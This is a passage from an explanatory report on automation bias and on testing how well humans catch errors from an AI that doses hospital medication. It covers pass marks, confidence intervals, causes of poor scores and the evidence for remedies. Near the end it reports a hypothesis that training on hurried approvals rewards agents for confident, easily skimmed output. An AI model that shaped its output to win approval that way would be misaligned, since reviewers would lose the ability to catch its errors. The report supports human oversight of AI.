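One method starts with the number of serious injuries the hospital will accept and works back to the share of errors that pharmacists may miss:

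highest acceptable miss rate = T / (E × S × D)

T is the acceptable number of serious injuries a year, and E is the number of errors the AI makes a year. S is the share of missed errors that get past later safeguards, and D is the share of those that seriously injure someone.

Suppose the hospital handles 20,000 orders for blood thinners a year and the AI gets one in 200 wrong, which makes 100 errors. Nurses stop half of the errors that pharmacists miss, and one in ten of the rest causes a serious injury. If the hospital accepts at most one such injury a year, pharmacists may miss 1 / (100 × 0.5 × 0.1), or 20 per cent. The pass mark is therefore 80 per cent, but it changes with the assumptions:

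| Situation | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| As described | 80% |
| Nurses stop no errors | 90% |
| The AI makes twice as many errors | 90% |
| Nurses stop no errors and the AI makes twice as many | 95% |

The estimate for the nurses could easily be too optimistic. They may stop half of all wrong doses but far fewer of those that a pharmacist has missed, because the same errors may be hard for both to spot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how Boeing relied on such an assumption. It rated the hazards of new flight-control software on the 737 Max by assuming how pilots would respond if the software activated wrongly. In two crashes, which killed 346 people, and one near miss, the pilots did not respond that way.

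The 80 per cent mark applies to ordinary work, where errors are rarer than in most tests, so a pharmacist who scores exactly 80 per cent in a test will probably score lower on the ward. The hospital also needs a limit on false alarms.

The mark applies to the pharmacists' average because total injuries depend on how many errors the whole team misses. But a team can average 80 per cent when four pharmacists catch 90 per cent of errors and the fifth catches only 40 per cent, so there should also be a minimum for each pharmacist.

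### A pass mark based on what most people achieve

The NRC bases the thresholds for some of its other indicators of reactor safety on both typical performance and harm. It set the first threshold so that about 95 per cent of plants would meet it, and the others using models of accident risk. For example, a plant leaves the best band if it has more than three unplanned emergency shutdowns in 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a year. The next thresholds, six and 25 shutdowns, correspond to increases in the expected frequency of core damage of one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 per reactor per year.

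The first threshold picks out unusual plants before they become dangerous. Used alone, it can hide a problem that everyone shares. If the pharmacists average 60 per cent, a threshold that nearly all of them can pass might be 50 per cent. But with an average of 60 per cent, the hospital can expect two serious injuries a year, twice its limit.

In *Criteria for identifying radiologists with acceptable screening mammography interpretive performance*, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2015) asked six breast-imaging experts to set limits for acceptable performance in reading mammograms. The experts first imagined 100 radiologists and decided what performance was just acceptable. They then saw how radiologists had actually performed, including the share who would pass, and voted again until they agreed. Radiologists outside the limits would be candidates for extra training.

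Earlier criteria required a hit rate of at least 75 per cent and a false-alarm rate between 5 and 12 per cent. Of 350 radiologists with enough data, 51 per cent met both. The new criteria allow a false-alarm rate of up to 15 per cent for radiologists who find at least 80 per cent of cancers, and between 3 and 12 per cent for those who find 75 to 79 per cent. Sixty-nine per cent met the new criteria.

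After seeing how many colleagues would fail, the experts kept the minimum hit rate at 75 per cent and relaxed only the limits on false alarms, mostly for radiologists who found more cancers. The weakness of the procedure is that it includes no calculation of how many patients are harmed when a radiologist finds only 75 per cent of cancers.

The pharmacy should require the harm-based mark and can use typical scores to help spot a ward or person with an unusual problem. If even the best pharmacists can't reach that mark, the hospital should look for an AI that makes fewer errors or add another safeguard, because lowering the mark wouldn't reduce the risk to patients.

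The usefulness of any pass mark also depends on who takes the test. The NRC noticed that a plant could get a good drill score by sending the same small, well-rehearsed team every time, so it added a second indicator, which requires at least 80 per cent of key emergency staff to have taken part in drills.

### When the result is too close to call

Suppose a pharmacist catches 42 of 50 planted overdoses, or 84 per cent, when the pass mark is 80 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 71 to 92 per cent, so her true hit rate could be above or below the pass mark. The hospital should record the result as inconclusive and test her further.

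If she keeps scoring 84 per cent, the lower end of the interval will reach 80 per cent after about 320 planted errors, or 80 working days at four a day. Until then, a second pharmacist could check her orders for blood thinners while she continues to handle cough syrup alone. This protects patients without treating an uncertain score as proof that she is incompetent.

The hospital must decide in advance how many errors to use. A pharmacist who catches 75 per cent of errors on average has about a one-in-four chance of scoring 80 per cent or more on a 50-error test. If the hospital lets her repeat the test until she passes, she has a 70 per cent chance of passing within four attempts.

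Good operators can also fail a test by chance when the sample is small. Miglioretti and colleagues included radiologists with as few as ten cancers in their records, and warned against judging people on small numbers. A radiologist whose true detection rate is 85 per cent has an 18 per cent chance of finding seven or fewer cancers out of ten, which is below the 75 per cent minimum.

A group result can be clear even when individual results aren't. If 25 pharmacists each face 50 errors and catch 84 per cent overall, the confidence interval is roughly 82 to 86 per cent, so the team meets the threshold.

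### Finding the cause of a poor score

A hospital that responds to every poor score with training will often treat the wrong problem. It can find the likely cause by changing the conditions and checking whether the score improves. This table uses invented figures to show the share of planted errors that pharmacists catch in each condition. Each condition uses different cases of equal difficulty.

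| Likely cause | Normal shift | Half as many orders | Evidence on the main screen | Ample time and all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person needs training (colleagues' scores in brackets) | 50% (85%) | 55% (90%) | 55% (90%) | 60% (95%) |
| The whole group is overloaded | 55% | 85% | 60% | 95% |
| The interface hides the evidence | 55% | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| The task is beyond human checking | 20% | 20% | 25% | 25% |

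A pharmacist who needs training misses errors that her colleagues catch, even when she has plenty of time. Before booking a course, the tester should check her false alarms, in case she can recognize errors but is too reluctant to flag them (a problem with her criterion rather than her sensitivity, d').

When the whole group is overloaded, nearly everyone improves once the queue shrinks. The log should also show shorter reviews and more unopened results at busy times. Testers should record how serious each mistake is, because a count alone can miss an effect of time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make pathologists follow wrong AI advice significantly more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

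If the interface is at fault, most pharmacists miss the same errors on quiet evenings as on busy ones, but catch them when the kidney results appear beside the dose. Workload and interface problems can occur together, since a pharmacist may skip an extra click only when she is busy. Testing a shorter queue and a better screen, separately and together, would show whether they do.

A task is beyond human checking if even specialists with ample time and all the evidence do little better than chance. Some work by AI agents may be like this. Reid and colleagues point out that long-term planning has no right answer that would show whether a plan is the best one, and that early errors compound at every later step. Retraining people won't help. The organisation has to limit what the AI may do, find another way to check its work, or do without the AI.

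### Which remedies have worked

#### Nudges

The most direct recent test of a remedy is the 2026 trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians, all trained in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half saw only the recommendations. The rest also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a rating and a traffic light for each case.

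Three language models supplied the ratings. According to the trial's registration, the light was red when their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange when it was higher but below 100 per cent, and green only at 100 per cent.

Physicians with the nudge scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning across all six cases (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with wrong advice, it would be about 15 points on those, but some of it may have come from physicians accepting more of the right advice.

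The traffic light was more than a nudge. It was in effect a second checker, because it gave physicians new evidence about which recommendations were wrong. A hospital that wants to copy it should also test what happens when the light is green and the advice is wrong, since different language models can make the same mistake. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure. It took place in a single session of about 75 minutes, and its registration lists no later retest.

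Small early gains from nudges don't always recur in a larger trial. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes prompts in health-record software encouraging doctors to follow guidelines for older patients with diabetes. Adherence rose by about 5.1 points in a pilot at two clinics, but the full randomised trial found no effect.

#### Experiencing failures in training

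Practising with an AI that fails seems to help people only with the kind of failure they have practised. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students (one later excluded) to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training, while for the others it worked perfectly.

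In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had experienced failures, 18 per cent overlooked the fault, compared with 80 per cent of those who had only heard a warning. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the first group's figure was still 18 per cent, but the second group's had fallen to 22 per cent, apparently because those students had learned from the first miss.

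The last fault came with a wrong diagnosis, which 74 per cent of students followed, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory found the reverse pattern, in which students who had encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor the system any better when no alarm sounded. A pharmacist's training should therefore include wrong doses as well as missing warnings.

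A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong, so they showed the strong kind of automation bias. These students may have needed practice weighing the evidence.

These groups were very small, and the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts because the test came straight after the training. The result also seems to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Both findings can be true if training reduces some errors without eliminating the bias.

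#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The case for making operators commit to an answer before seeing the AI's is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 US clinicians to see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Those who saw the AI first scored 85 per cent, and those who judged first scored 82 per cent after consulting it. The difference was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect gaps of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

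One reason may be that the AI was shown the clinicians' answers when they went first. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time in that group and 3 per cent of the time in the other. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should hide the pharmacist's answer from the AI until both have finished.

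The trial planted no wrong advice, so it measured overall accuracy rather than how well clinicians catch errors, and it had no later retest. But judging first did not help in the heart-sound experiment either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of psychiatric violence, in which three ways of forcing people to think failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. It also cites research in which such measures worked better than explanations in one-off decisions. The strictest versions can improve decisions but are unpleasant to use, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can become a ritual or make people cling to a mistaken first view.

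#### Richer explanations

Giving people more information about the AI's advice can change how often they follow it without making them better at spotting errors. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75 per cent of trials. Across all versions of the interface, participants rejected 28 per cent of the correct advice and 39 per cent of the wrong advice, which corresponds to a d' of only about 0.3, and richer interfaces did not improve it.

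Explanations may reduce over-reliance on AI when they make checking its answer easier than doing the task from scratch. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations had this effect only under that condition. A link to the kidney result would probably help the pharmacist more than three paragraphs on why the dose is safe.

#### Fewer alarms and fewer reviews

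Accidents give good reason to think that fewer, better alarms would help. When Air France Flight 447 lost reliable speed readings over the Atlantic in 2009, the autopilot switched off and the crew stalled the aircraft. An analysis cited by Kahn and colleagues found that a flurry of alerts made it overwhelmingly difficult for the pilots to recognise what was happening. But fewer alarms made little difference to how well the nuclear crews at Halden performed. The hospital should therefore measure whether pharmacists act on more real alarms after the change, and repeat the measurement some months later.

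There is even less evidence for a specific limit on reviews per person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts, but gives no figures for how much each improves detection. The 20-minute limit on screening at European airports turned out to be stricter than necessary to maintain performance at an ordinary pace.

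A hospital can find its own workload limit by randomly assigning evenings to 40 or 60 orders per pharmacist per hour. If the lower pace raises the hit rate from 75 to 85 per cent, about 250 planted errors at each pace would give the hospital an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if results vary widely between pharmacists. Repeating the comparison after six months would show whether the benefit lasts once the slower pace is routine.

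### Training and rules in air defence

Kahn and colleagues describe how the US Army and Navy used similar weapon systems under very different rules. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's ship-based AEGIS both detect and identify aircraft and missiles, and both can fire without human input, though an operator can halt the attack.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because operators have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said that Patriot training emphasised rote drills over judgment. The system had also performed well in the 1991 Gulf War. Kahn and colleagues argue that the guidance, training and past performance together led operators to react quickly and trust the system, which contributed to the friendly-fire deaths in 2003. Requiring human approval made little difference when so much encouraged operators to give it. In some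 of the 2003 incidents, the system was not in its fully automatic mode, and a person had confirmed the wrong target.

The Navy relied more on human judgment. Several qualified sailors help to identify each contact on AEGIS, and a 1991 training manual included a warning that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people, although AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one.

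The comparison suggests that rules and training influence which way operators err, but it is not an experiment. The services had different missions, and nobody has compared their accident rates per hour of use. The Navy manual also appeared three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so we can't tell from it how that crew had trained. Both cases still suggest that a hospital that tells pharmacists to be more sceptical of the AI should then check whether they have started rejecting more correct doses.

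Another common response is to change the software without training people. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and added more prominent alerts to keep drivers attentive while its driver-assistance system steered. Drivers got written notes that they could ignore. Four months later, the US road safety regulator opened a new investigation, partly into the update.

### Redesign, retrain or automate

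Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi believe that training alone can't fix the problem because the way companies build AI agents makes people worse at supervising them. Agents produce plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, and ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention. Users also get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will reward agents for producing more of it, which makes careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to design agents around the limits of human attention. For instance, an agent could present related actions together and ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgment. They also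 want employers to plant errors to detect declining attention, schedule regular work without AI, and avoid choosing reviewers who benefit from approving the output.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and supervising it means following a plan as it unfolds. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but don't accept that these can solve fatigue after hours of approvals.

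The volume of agents' output clearly leaves people short of time and attention, and some evidence suggests that skills fade without practice. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by planting equally difficult errors in the work of two versions of an agent, only one of which had trained on user approvals, and giving both to the same reviewers. The proposed remedies also need testing, particularly since one of them is to make people judge before they see the agent's answer.

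Kahn and colleagues put more weight on training, clear communication and consistent rules. They recommend qualification standards for users, and their comparison of aircraft makers partly supports this approach. Airbus generally prevents pilots from exceeding safe limits, while Boeing lets them override the automation, and both have good safety records when training and operations match the design. This suggests that no single design is necessary, though pilots get far more training than most people who supervise AI. The two groups of researchers partly agree, since Kahn and colleagues also want better interfaces and Mitchell and colleagues also want better training.

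A third option is to let automated checks handle routine approvals and keep people for rare, serious decisions. The file system that Zhong and colleagues built for coding agents goes some way in this direction. Mitchell and colleagues likewise favour automated checks for anything that needs no judgment. Whether people should stop reviewing everything else depends on three measurable quantities. Automation catches more errors when:

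a × q > r

Here a is the share of errors that the automated check flags, q is the share of flagged errors that people then catch, and r is the share they catch when they review everything. If tired pharmacists catch 50 per cent of errors when they review every order but 90 per cent of the errors in a short list of flagged orders, the check needs to flag at least 56 per cent of all errors for them to catch more by reviewing only the list.

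Over time, q may fall as pharmacists who see only flagged cases get out of practice or assume that most of the checking has already been done. Errors that the automated check doesn't flag will also reach the ward without a pharmacist seeing them. A hospital that makes the change should keep measuring both parts by planting some errors ahead of the automated check and others directly in the pharmacists' queue.
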